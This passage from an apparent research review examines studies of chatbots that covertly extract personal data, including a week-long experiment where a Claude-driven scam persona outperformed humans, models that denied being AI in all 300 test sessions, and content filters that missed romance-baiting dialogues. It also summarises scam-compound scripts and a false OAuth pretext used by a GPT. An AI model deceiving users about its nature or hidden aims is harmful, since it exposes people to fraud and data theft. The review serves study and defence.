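The adaptive version's lead of about 40 points over the baseline is more likely to be real, but every comparison in the table depends on the same six or so people who talked to the baseline chatbot. If two or three of them happened to be reserved, all the strategies would look better than they are. The paper reports a significant difference between the versions (p < 0.001), but the test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the data as about 250 independent observations, when only about 42 people were in the targeted half of the trial.

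The researchers also say that the method works with any model, because success did not vary between GPT-4o and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, one of them small. But GPT-4o wrote all the replies that participants saw. The other models only handled background tasks such as choosing strategies, so the result doesn't show that a small model could carry on such a conversation by itself.

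To protect participants' anonymity, the researchers did not check whether the information was true. Participants said after the experiment that it was genuine. Their assurances are some evidence, since most of the assurances that researchers could check in the 502-person trial were true. But an invented phone number would have counted as a success in this trial, and a cautious student might have made one up.

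The participants' youth and technical background could have raised or lowered the amount they disclosed. The researchers argue that students are more careful about privacy than most people, so the general public would disclose more. But students may also be more used to telling chatbots about their lives.

### Whether users became suspicious

According to the abstract, users failed to detect the manipulation and rated the chatbots that used it as more empathetic and trustworthy. The evidence that users failed to detect it is weaker than the evidence for the success rates. Participants rated the chatbots for trust, usability, effort, frustration and similar qualities, but none of these scales measured whether they suspected the chatbot of having a hidden purpose, and people can be satisfied with a chatbot while noticing that it asks for too much personal information.

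When the chatbot sought one kind of information, the paper's statistics show no significant differences between versions in trust (p = 0.15), satisfaction (p = 0.30) or negative opinions (p = 0.25), although its text states that all the ratings differed. The groups were small, so the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that users felt equally at ease with each version. In the other half of the trial, where chatbots sought any personal information, users trusted the adaptive version significantly more than the baseline. Because the baseline also had a hidden aim, the trial did not test whether people would have trusted an honest assistant more.

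In their comments, many participants said they thought the questions were there to help with the task. One believed the chatbot was asking for more information so that it could solve the problem better. Du and colleagues expected the same of people who use a travel chatbot, and the comments support the idea that a useful service can itself act as a pretext.

Friendliness seems to have mattered less, at least for the adaptive chatbot, which worked best. People praised it mainly for competent guidance, and some of its users found it impersonal. But one participant in the trial said it was hard to refuse a chatbot that seemed so enthusiastic. This suggests that some people feel a social obligation towards software, which reciprocity depends on.

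Participants complained that chatbots using social influence, deception or random switching went off topic or gave irrelevant answers. Outside an experiment, people might stop using a chatbot that did this.

### Why the two trials seem to disagree

In the Tsinghua trial, every technique collected more data than the baseline, whereas in the 502-person trial the chatbot with social techniques collected less than the one that simply asked. The results differ mainly because the trials made different comparisons. Zhan and colleagues compared their reciprocal chatbot with one that asked openly in every exchange. The Tsinghua baseline had to hide its aim and had no strategy for bringing up the subject, so it may often have failed to ask. Some of the other Tsinghua chatbots did ask outright, as with the phone number, but the trial had no chatbot that asked with neither a hidden aim nor a strategy.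 It therefore shows that a chatbot with a hidden aim collects more if it has a strategy, but it doesn't show that pretexting collects more than a plain request.

The trials also measured success differently. Zhan and colleagues counted all the personal data users disclosed, which favours a chatbot that asks many questions about age and hobbies. The Tsinghua researchers mainly measured whether a chatbot had obtained the right kind of information, for which one well-prepared question is enough. The same chatbot can therefore rank high on one measure and low on the other, as the results for social influence show.

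The trials' findings on pretext are fairly consistent. The larger trial used no invented reasons for asking, and its participants were quick to notice questions that had no obvious purpose. One participant, who had already shared names and addresses while telling the user-benefit chatbot about family relationships, found it odd and distracting when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact information. Another wanted advice on changing jobs and expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age. Participants expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbot. The student who wanted reminders gave a stranger's software the same sort of contact details without complaint, because the request came with a reason. These are only a few conversations, but they are consistent with the photocopier experiment, in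 which a larger favour needed a reason that made sense.

The evidence on rapport is harder to combine because, apart from appeals to reciprocity, the Tsinghua strategies contained little of what made the larger trial's reciprocal chatbot friendly. In both trials, a less social approach got more of what the researchers were counting. Rapport may do more to keep people from becoming wary than to make them answer. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed about empathic chatbots said they did nothing to protect their privacy in those conversations. A few only typed, because they found it easier to get absorbed and reveal too much when they spoke aloud.

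The earlier, larger trial gives better evidence of whether users become suspicious, because it had an honest chatbot for comparison, about 20 times as many people in each group and a question about whether the chatbot had asked for too much. The Tsinghua researchers say that, unlike their own contented users, people in that trial still saw a high privacy risk even when the chatbot used a strategy. That was true of the user-benefit chatbot but not of the reciprocal one, which people trusted about as much as the honest chatbot. So the larger trial had already shown that a chatbot can collect personal data without seeming especially risky, but not that it can do so while pursuing a particular fact.

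## Language models compared with human operators over days and weeks

The trials of system prompts compared chatbots with other chatbots in conversations that lasted minutes. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, describes an experiment that gave a model and human operators the same job and enough time to do it. The paper is about romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends or courts a stranger by text message for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

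### Scripts, personas and a list of facts to obtain

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders of this business in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had survived trafficking into scam compounds, the guarded sites where the fraud companies operate. The other 30 were more senior and included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

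According to the insiders, workers first contact strangers in bulk and drop those who seem poor, skeptical or slow to reply. They spend weeks or months building trust with the rest. Once a target trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who extracts the money.

The low-level workers improvised little. A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myanmar recalled being trained to give targets "emotional value" and then copying and pasting from scripted dialogues. Another survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The character seemed financially independent, and few men would ask about the details of her work.

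Workers also had to obtain what their bosses called "key information" in the first few conversations: the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team used the answers to decide whether to continue. Several of these details were among those that people in the 502-person trial gave most often to every kind of chatbot. They may not be very sensitive, but they help fraudsters decide whom to pursue.

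Documents from the compounds support the insiders' accounts. Khaosod English's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) describes a 24-page character sketch of "Mila", who had supposedly grown rich by trading gold options. Her invented past included a husband who died of leukaemia, bullying at school and a move to an uncle's home in South Africa. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former worker says his bosses supplied scripts for each day of a week, including when to bring up cryptocurrency. Reuters' *Exclusive-Scammers' abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026) reports that journalists found profiles of targets beside scripts. One profile gave a Japanese retiree's phone number and bank balance, and another concerned an American woman who had disclosed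 that she was a victim of domestic abuse.

### How a script compares with a system prompt

A script like Mila's works much like a system prompt. It provides a character, a life story, an order of topics and a list of things to find out, and the target never sees it. Gressel and colleagues used the scammers' playbooks to write the instructions for their own model, so the method needed little adaptation.

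Human operators and models differ mainly in what it takes to make them follow instructions. The companies train workers for weeks, set them quotas and threaten them with violence, and some workers who get out describe the scripts to researchers. A model needs only the text, provided it doesn't refuse. But a person can judge when to abandon the script. Insiders said companies left the final stage to their most skilled staff because it requires improvising and sensing when the target is resisting.

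Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of scam labour is routine conversation that a model could take over. The figure is the share of staff who worked on first contact and trust-building in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so it doesn't measure how much of each job is routine. A handover to senior staff seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described it.

The companies were already using language models, mainly to help their workers. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in their drafts or a target's messages to get a polished text, a translation or a suggested reply. None described a model handling the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than using a model for this.

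OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to support false personas and to write and translate messages to targets. Another OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a network that had automated more of the work. Its advertisements sent Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what type of woman and relationship they wanted, and directed them to the messaging app Telegram. There, the men received both human and automated replies until a "mentor" began pressing them for payments. OpenAI could not verify how much money the network made.

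*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use language models, casts more doubt on automation. It finds that most of the methods criminals discuss still require laborious manual work, such as copying, pasting and editing a model's output.

### A week with one human partner and one model

Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers mainly from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person, and the other was a software agent that used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. The volunteers believed both were human.

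The human partners worked at the same university and had six hours of training. The human and model partners both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, with similar personas but different details. The model's plan began with food, hobbies and childhood memories and became more personal over the week. On the fourth day, its character claimed to be ill, which drew sympathy. On the fifth, the character mentioned helping a friend improve an app.

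The final request was to install a harmless mobile app. It stood in for a scammer's request to install a fake investment platform, but put none of the volunteer's money at risk. Nobody asked for a particular piece of personal data, and the researchers did not count what the volunteers disclosed.

Afterwards, the volunteers rated each partner on three questionnaires about trust and connection, which the researchers averaged into one score. The model scored significantly higher than the human (p = 0.007), with the clearest lead on emotional trust and sense of connection. It also scored higher on reliability and trust in online conversation, but these differences were not significant. The online conversation scale included a statement about feeling comfortable sharing personal details with the partner, which was the closest the survey came to measuring disclosure.

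The volunteers also complied more often with the model, with 46% installing its app and 18% installing the human's. This gap is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75 under the conversion used for the earlier experiments. That is as large as the original foot-in-the-door effect, though later research found smaller effects.

### Ten people against four

Only 22 people completed the experiment, so the two percentages represent about ten and four people. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65% for the model and from 7% to 39% for the human.

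The paper reports the difference as significant but gives no p-value. Because every volunteer received both requests, a suitable test depends on how many people installed one app but not the other. If there were ten installations for the model and four for the human, the difference would be significant at the usual 0.05 level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. If one of them had not, the p-value would be about 0.07.

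The human and the model also used different pretexts, with the human recommending a puzzle app and the model a productivity app. A volunteer might have had more use for the productivity app. The model's character had also prepared for the request two days earlier. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of who asked from the effect of the pretext.

Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest rather than distress. But people who enjoyed one of the conversations were presumably more likely to stay, and most of those who stayed preferred talking to the model. They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

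That preference may explain the higher trust. Volunteers described the model as a good listener who was interested in everything they said, and one called its company "almost addictive". The human partners were talking to volunteers as part of their ordinary jobs and may have been less attentive. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive, so the human partners probably did worse than workers in a scam compound would have. They call this a conservative estimate of what a syndicate can do, but the experiment may also exaggerate the model's advantage over real scammers.

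Later writers have repeated the result without mentioning these limits. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud that uses generative AI, cites the 46% and 18% figures as direct evidence that such systems already outperform human operators, without giving the sample size alongside them. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model can keep up a human persona for a week and make people like it. When the model forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, the volunteers accepted its excuses.

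### What changes when people know it is a machine

The volunteers thought they were talking to people, so when the model's character described missing his parents, they had reason to believe a real person was confiding in them. The experiment shows how well a model can take over a human social engineer's role, including the false identity, but not whether the same techniques work for a chatbot that users know is software.

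*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, reports a study in which 492 students in Germany took turns with an unseen partner in answering a set of questions. The partner's answers came either from real students or from an older Google model, PaLM 2, playing fictional students. The researchers had collected all these answers in advance, but participants thought the exchange was live.

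When participants believed they were talking to a person and the questions were emotional, they felt closer to the model than to the real students (4.5 versus 3.9 on a nine-point scale). The model's answers contained more self-disclosure, and participants who received more of it disclosed slightly more themselves. This is consistent with people reciprocating disclosure, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.18) and the answers came from only six fictional characters and six real people.

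The researchers then told other participants that their partner was an AI, whether or not it was. These participants felt less close to their partner than those who believed it was human (an average of 3.7 versus 4.2), and their answers were about 8% shorter. But they used about the same share of their words to talk about themselves, their emotions and their relationships.

These measures don't show whether people would hand over their data. Software counted certain kinds of words, so a sentence about feeling lonely would score highly and a phone number would not score at all. The partner also never asked for anything that could have harmed anyone, so participants had little reason to be suspicious.

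Research interviews allow a comparison in which the AI is disclosed and the questions are asked for their stated purpose. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), people were interviewed by text and knew whether the interviewer was an AI or a trained human. Those interviewed by the AI skipped more questions. The researchers suggest that refusing to answer a machine may be less socially awkward, or that the AI's repeated follow-up questions became tedious. They also left out the usual rapport-building introduction, which they think probably hurt the human interviewers more than the AI.

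*AInterviewer* (2026), a paper about software for such interviews, reports a similar comparison, possibly from the same experiment. The AI interviews produced more text in total because the AI wrote its questions faster, and the answers were about as specific as those the human interviewers got. A chatbot that is open about being an AI may therefore collect more information even if it gets more refusals, because it can ask more questions in the same time.

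### Denials and content filters

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether existing safeguards would have exposed or stopped their agent. They gave its persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model whether it was an AI. They used five versions of the question, some of which appealed to ethics, and asked each version 20 times. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 sessions.

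All three models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may answer differently. But the result shows that in 2025 an operator's instructions could outweigh a user's direct question. In the week-long experiment, one volunteer became suspicious because the model's answers were so kind, asked whether the partner was using AI, and believed the denial.

The researchers then tested three content filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. Ethical rules prevented them from sending real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues. Specialists in these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism.

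According to the paper's abstract, the filters detected 0.0% of the dialogues. They did flag some (OpenAI's filter 18.8%, Llama Guard 2.0% and Perspective 1.6%), but the researchers judged every flag to be a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's filter had classed a friendly tease as harassment.

Counting all the flags as failures may be slightly harsh, because OpenAI's filter flagged scam dialogues more often than ordinary conversations, of which it flagged only 0.4%. This was at least partly because each scam dialogue ran to hundreds of messages, which gave the filter more chances to make a mistake. But a developer who checked the flagged message would have found nothing wrong with it.

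Llama Guard caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which used threats and urgent language. The romance-baiting dialogues stopped before any request for money, so they consisted mostly of sympathy, flattery and questions about the other person's life. The same would be true of many conversations with the reciprocal chatbot in the 502-person trial. A filter that looks for abusive or plainly criminal messages finds little to flag in either kind of conversation.

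### Models and people as persuaders

Much larger experiments have compared how persuasive models and people are. They measured opinions and donations, not disclosures, so they provide only indirect evidence about collecting personal data.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not learn whether their partner was a human or a model. Some of the human persuaders were championship-level debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat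 on a neutral subject.

The models' advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Rapport seems to have mattered less, since human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

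That advantage is of limited use for getting information out of a person. It also can't explain the results of the week-long experiment, because Gressel and colleagues' agent wrote short messages at a human pace. If the agent did win more trust, its constant attention is a more likely reason.

The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. However, an operator who has obtained someone's date of birth keeps it, even if the person soon stops trusting the chatbot.

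Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden instruction in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, they used the system prompt to instruct some participants' chatbots to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary version during those eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

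Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people supporting a specific payment. The covert effect is far below the benchmark of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations from experiments with human askers, while the open one falls within it.

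The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, because few conversations lead naturally to it. An operator who wanted personal data would have much less trouble, since nearly any request for advice gives a chatbot a reason to ask about the user, and the user has to answer only once.

Lack of exposure was not the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with few openings, but their opinions changed no more. People who already trusted the chatbot changed their opinions slightly more than those who did not, but the difference was not significant.

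Although the chatbot had instructions to be subtle, its users rated it as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary version did. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

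## What measurements and incidents show about deployed chatbots

Researchers wrote the system prompts in all of these trials and kept the transcripts. It is much harder to find out whether anyone runs such chatbots outside the laboratory, because their operators would have no reason to publish the prompts and users may not notice anything odd. Most of the field evidence comes from OpenAI's store of custom GPTs, where outsiders can read part of each chatbot's configuration.

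In January 2024, two months after OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* warned that people could easily build malicious ones. Users could not see who had built a GPT, although OpenAI could identify the builder from payment details.

### How data leaves ChatGPT

According to OpenAI, builders of custom GPTs cannot view individual conversations with their GPTs, but an outside app or service connected to a GPT may receive relevant parts of what the user types.

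OpenAI calls a custom connection of this kind an Action. The operator lists the fields an Action can send, such as a city or an email address, and describes each one in ordinary language. During a conversation, the model decides whether to use the Action, picks out whatever fits the descriptions and sends it. Users agree to the connection without first seeing exactly what it will send, according to *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026).

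To see what ChatGPT sends, Carrillo and colleagues set up three services modelled on connections they had found in the store. A weather service received only the location the user had typed, with nothing added from the user's device. A second service asked for the user's original text and received the whole message, including personal details, even though the field's description included an instruction to mask names. The third copied a résumé builder with fields including salary, past jobs and email address. The model filled in as many fields as it could from the message and left the rest blank.

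The connection therefore collected what users volunteered, and in that test the model did not press for the missing details. An operator who wanted them would also need a system prompt telling the chatbot to ask. Studies of Actions show which GPTs could pass on personal data, but they provide little evidence of how hard any of them pressed users for it.

### What custom GPTs could send

Carrillo and José Such, both on the team behind the store study, also worked on the 502-person trial. For the store study, the team combined GPTs it found through a third-party index in April 2024 with an existing collection, for a total of 343,122 different GPTs. Only 8,192 (2.4%) had an Action. The researchers could reliably read the fields of 5,286 of those, which had 44,102 fields in total. They then trained software on 775 hand-labelled examples to sort the fields into 83 kinds of personal data.

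About 35% of the fields could carry personal or sensitive data. This figure sounds alarming, but it covers very different things.

| What the field could carry | Number of fields | Share of all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | 5,083 | 11.5% |
| Web addresses | 2,568 | 5.8% |
| Language | 2,493 | 5.7% |
| Passwords | 779 | 1.8% |
| Email addresses | 654 | 1.5% |
| Dates of birth | 148 | 0.3% |
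| Phone numbers | 93 | 0.2% |
| Home addresses | 32 | 0.1% |

The first three rows make up two-thirds of the 35%. A user's language is rarely secret, and a web address usually reveals little. The details an impersonator would want are much rarer, but people did use the GPTs that could send them. GPTs with a field for email addresses had had about 347,000 conversations in total, and those with a field for phone numbers about 171,000. Nobody knows how many of those conversations involved a user giving either.

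Fields that collect conversation text are a greater concern, because people put almost anything into a conversation. Carrillo and colleagues counted 1,831 GPTs that captured this text, and only about 0.5% of them acknowledged this in their privacy policies.

The policies were generally poor. Only 792 GPTs (15%) had a policy that mentioned every kind of personal data they could send, and 753 of those could send none. By the paper's counts, roughly 3,900 GPTs had at least one field for personal data, so the remaining 39 were only about 1% of the GPTs that needed a full disclosure.

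Much of this looks like carelessness. Some operators linked to pages on the Canadian government's website instead of their own policy. One asked for the user's original message and added an instruction to replace names with asterisks, which someone trying to deceive users would be unlikely to do. That operator apparently believed that ChatGPT would follow the instruction.

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) found similar signs of inexperience. Nearly 2% of the GPTs with Actions still contained a sample connection, supplied by OpenAI's building tool, that could fetch a user's phone number and email address. The operators had probably forgotten to remove it.

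Wu and colleagues gathered about 119,000 GPTs in May 2024, with 4,592 different Actions. They used a language model to sort the data the Actions collected into 145 types. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five items, and a fifth collected at least ten. Of the GPTs with Actions, 46.5% could collect search queries, 6.5% email addresses, 0.5% birthdays and 0.4% phone numbers. The two teams used different methods, but both found that few GPTs were set up to send the details needed to contact or impersonate someone.

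Wu and colleagues also report that 9.1% of these GPTs collected security credentials, which OpenAI forbids. Most of the credentials were API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to one another. Only 0.7% collected passwords.

In one example, a user told a recipe GPT which ingredients were in the kitchen and mentioned that a doctor had found high blood sugar. The recipe service received a short list of ingredients and the words "low carb". An advertising service connected to the same GPT received the whole message, including the blood sugar. Another advertising service, AdIntelli, was connected to 3.5% of the GPTs with Actions. As with the benefits chatbot, the service itself was the pretext, and nobody had to persuade the user, who had a good reason to give the information and no cause to think about advertisers.

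Another example is closer to conversational pretexting. When someone asked a task-management GPT to log in to an account, it requested a username and password and said it needed them for OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets people connect two services without giving one the password for the other, so the reason was false, as Wu and colleagues point out. But it sounds technical and routine to a user who has never heard of OAuth. The operator may have meant to mislead people or may have misunderstood the standard, or the model may have made up the explanation, but the user would get the same false reason in each case.

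### Eight GPTs that collected more than they needed

The finding that eight custom GPTs collected data their functions did not require comes from *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025). The researchers took a list of GPTs from June 2024 and tested 10,000 of them over the following months. For 1,293 with outside connections, a language model compared each GPT's instructions with the data it collected and flagged 18 that seemed to collect too much. The researchers then tried these themselves. The model had been wrong about four, another four had services that no longer responded, and one required users to sign up first. They confirmed eight. (These numbers add up to 17, and the paper doesn't account for the other one.)

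Six of the eight collected email addresses. Four of those six did so for feedback or a possible follow-up, and three of those four let the user leave the field empty. Of the others, one took a company name to write a LinkedIn message, and one took a full name and birthday to begin a "digital immortalization process".

The most troubling was a GPT that made online résumés. It asked users to choose a password, although its server generated one anyway. The researchers worry that people will type a password they use elsewhere. The fake recruitment agency in Stajano and Wilson's collection deliberately used the same trick to get jobseekers' PINs. The résumé GPT may have been badly designed rather than deceptive, and a list of the data it collects isn't enough to tell which.

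Eight out of 1,293 is about 0.6%. The true share could be higher, because the researchers checked only the GPTs that the language model flagged and could not find any it missed.

The same researchers obtained the system prompts of 98.8% of the 10,000 GPTs. They used these prompts to study how operators protect their instructions, whether operators copy one another and whether GPTs collect unnecessary data. They don't report looking for prompts that tell a chatbot to win a user's trust before asking for something, though searching a collection like this would be the most direct way to find one.

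### Misuse and broken rules in the store

Other studies looked for GPTs that break OpenAI's rules. The largest, *GPTracker* (2025), collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months. It identified 2,051 of them (about 0.3%) as misused, using a scoring system based on a language model, followed by human review. It sorted these into ten forbidden scenarios, including illegal activity. Many of these GPTs give users something they should not have, rather than targeting them.

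A smaller part of the study concerns harm to users. The researchers found 50 malicious web domains in 446 GPTs, and security services had labelled 33 of them as phishing. In those cases, the outside page would presumably collect the data, with the GPT directing users there. Within two weeks, OpenAI removed 1,316 of the first 1,804 GPTs that the researchers reported. Those GPTs had been public until then, so OpenAI's own review had evidently missed them or let them through.

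*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher figure, with 58.7% of the 782 GPTs tested giving at least one reply that broke OpenAI's rules. The two figures are so far apart because Rodriguez and colleagues searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" rather than sampling it as a whole. They then sent each GPT five requests it should refuse and counted a single bad reply as a failure. The failure rate was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones, and 7.4% for those on cybersecurity.

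The test measured how GPTs responded when a user asked for something forbidden, so the 58.7% figure doesn't measure how many take data from users. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that most of the violations came from the underlying model and that customisation tended only to amplify them. OpenAI bans GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, but its store offered plenty of them. A romantic GPT with an Action that sends conversation text would have both rapport with users and a means of collecting their data. None of these studies reports how many GPTs had both, although comparing the existing datasets might provide an answer.

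### The fake "Plus 5.6" model

In late September 2026 the security company Huntress found criminals using a custom GPT to infect computers. The criminals had named it "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official OpenAI model, and bought ads so that it appeared in Google's results when people searched for ChatGPT. The ads led to a page on the real ChatGPT website.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that the GPT gave almost the same reply whatever the user typed. It claimed that ChatGPT was having availability problems and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a page that imitated a routine security check and told visitors to copy a command and run it on their computers. Those who did installed a remote-access trojan, which let the attackers search files, watch the screen and use the webcam and microphone.

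Zorz (2026) reports in *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* that Huntress linked at least 40 incidents to the outside page and confirmed that two came through a custom GPT. The others may have started elsewhere, so the count does not show that the fake ChatGPT model had dozens of victims. OpenAI removed the GPT after Huntress reported it, and researchers found a second one two days later.

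This was social engineering, with an invented outage as the pretext. But the GPT could give only one fixed answer, which contained no questions about the user and no friendly language. The scheme worked because people trusted the address in their browser. A static page would have worked too if the criminals could have put one on ChatGPT's website.

Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a campaign in July that began with a fake download page, which the attackers had published on Anthropic's own Claude website using its content-sharing feature. The campaign hit more than 29 organisations. In other cases, attackers published conversations with ChatGPT, Grok or Claude that contained harmful advice and got them to the top of search results. In each of these attacks, the criminals relied on people's trust in an AI company and made little use of its model's conversational abilities. They may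 not have needed those abilities, since a trojan that can search someone's files collects more data than a chatbot could by asking.

### Companion apps

Replika, a companion app from the US company Luka, offers people an AI friend or partner, and users tell it about their moods, health and relationships. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing the data, that its privacy policy was inadequate and that it had no effective way of keeping children out. These findings do not establish that Luka had Replika befriend people in order to get information from them.

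In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Its questions included how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC uses such orders to study an industry, and they do not accuse any company of breaking the law.

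A companion app's operator has little need for a hidden plan to draw people out. Users come to the app to talk about themselves, and the operator, unlike the builder of a custom GPT, normally receives every message. It might still instruct the chatbot to ask about a user's family and remember her birthday. She may enjoy this, because a friend would do the same, but it also gives the operator a more detailed profile of her. Since the instruction could be meant to please the user or to collect her data, even a leaked prompt might not reveal why the operator wrote it.

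### Chatbots that ask for contact details

Chatbots also collect contact details for ordinary commercial reasons, a practice called lead capture. For example, when a visitor to a company's website asks about a price, the chatbot asks for a name and an email address or phone number so that a salesperson can follow up. The visitor can usually guess this purpose. Such a chatbot resembles the user-benefit chatbot in the 502-person trial more than the reciprocal one.

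Companies seldom publish the system prompts behind such chatbots. No published prompt from a named commercial chatbot seems to combine a request for contact details with instructions to build trust and hide the purpose. The configurations of custom GPTs are a partial substitute. Of the eight GPTs that collected unnecessary data, one required an email address for a possible follow-up. Of the GPTs with Actions that Wu and colleagues examined, 0.8% used a connection from the website company Wix that collects names and email addresses. One would expect both practices from a small business looking for customers.

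A friendly manner is standard in sales, for both people and chatbots. A sales chatbot that sympathises with a visitor's problem and then asks for her phone number uses some of the same techniques as the reciprocal chatbot. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on what the operator intends and what the visitor understands, and the prompt alone may not show either.

### Why the lack of cases proves little

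The closest documented case is the flirtatious receptionist in OpenAI's account of a fraud network that targeted Indonesian men. It was warm and hid its purpose, but it collected the men's answers as a way to deliver the men to people who would demand money. Apart from this case, there seems to be no public record of a deployed chatbot that befriends users to collect personal data without their realising it.

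There are some reasons to think such chatbots really are rare. Criminals have quicker methods, as "Plus 5.6" showed, and legitimate companies get a lot of data just by offering a useful service. If covert collectors had been common in OpenAI's store in 2024, the comparison of 1,293 GPTs' instructions with their data collection would probably have revealed a few.

But the researchers could easily have missed a small number of collectors. Suppose that none of the 1,293 tested GPTs was a deliberate collector and that the researchers would have recognised one. The true rate could still be as high as 0.23%, at the 95% confidence level. People had created more than three million GPTs by January 2024. If 2.4% of them had outside connections, that rate would mean up to about 170 collectors. This is only a rough upper limit, since many of those GPTs were private and the tested ones may not have been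 typical.

The store studies also don't cover chatbots that operators run on their own websites. A careful operator who wants transcripts has reason to use one, because researchers can't download its configuration and every message reaches the operator without an Action. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* announces that plugins will replace custom GPTs, and Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) gives the date in its title, although OpenAI says that arrangements may vary by plan. Plugins can combine an operator's instructions with connected apps, the two things a covert collector would need. At the end of September, OpenAI also began to let other companies offer their software inside ChatGPT, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). The published measurements, most of which date from 2024, cover neither plugins nor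 this third-party software.

Successful collection also leaves little trace. Huntress noticed "Plus 5.6" because people's computers began to run malicious software, which security companies monitor for. No comparable monitoring detects someone telling a chatbot her date of birth. If a fraudster uses it months later, she will have little reason to connect the fraud with a pleasant conversation. Users of the reciprocal chatbot in the 502-person trial trusted it, so they too would have had little to report.

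Researchers could look for such operators without waiting for complaints. They could talk to many deployed chatbots as invented people, give each chatbot a different email address and phone number, and record which details it asked for and why it said it needed them. Any later message to one of those addresses would show which operator had kept or passed on the details. Carrillo and colleagues tested only up to the point where data left ChatGPT and explicitly excluded what operators do with it afterwards.

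## Whether users, warnings and software can detect the manipulation

Hardly anyone monitors deployed chatbots for covert data collection, so users would usually have to notice it themselves. Many would expect to succeed, because they believe deceivers give themselves away. Levine (2018) notes that people across cultures, religions and languages share this belief and think liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. A chatbot shows neither sign, but this makes it harder to catch than a human liar only to the extent that these signs help people detect lies.

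### How well people catch human liars

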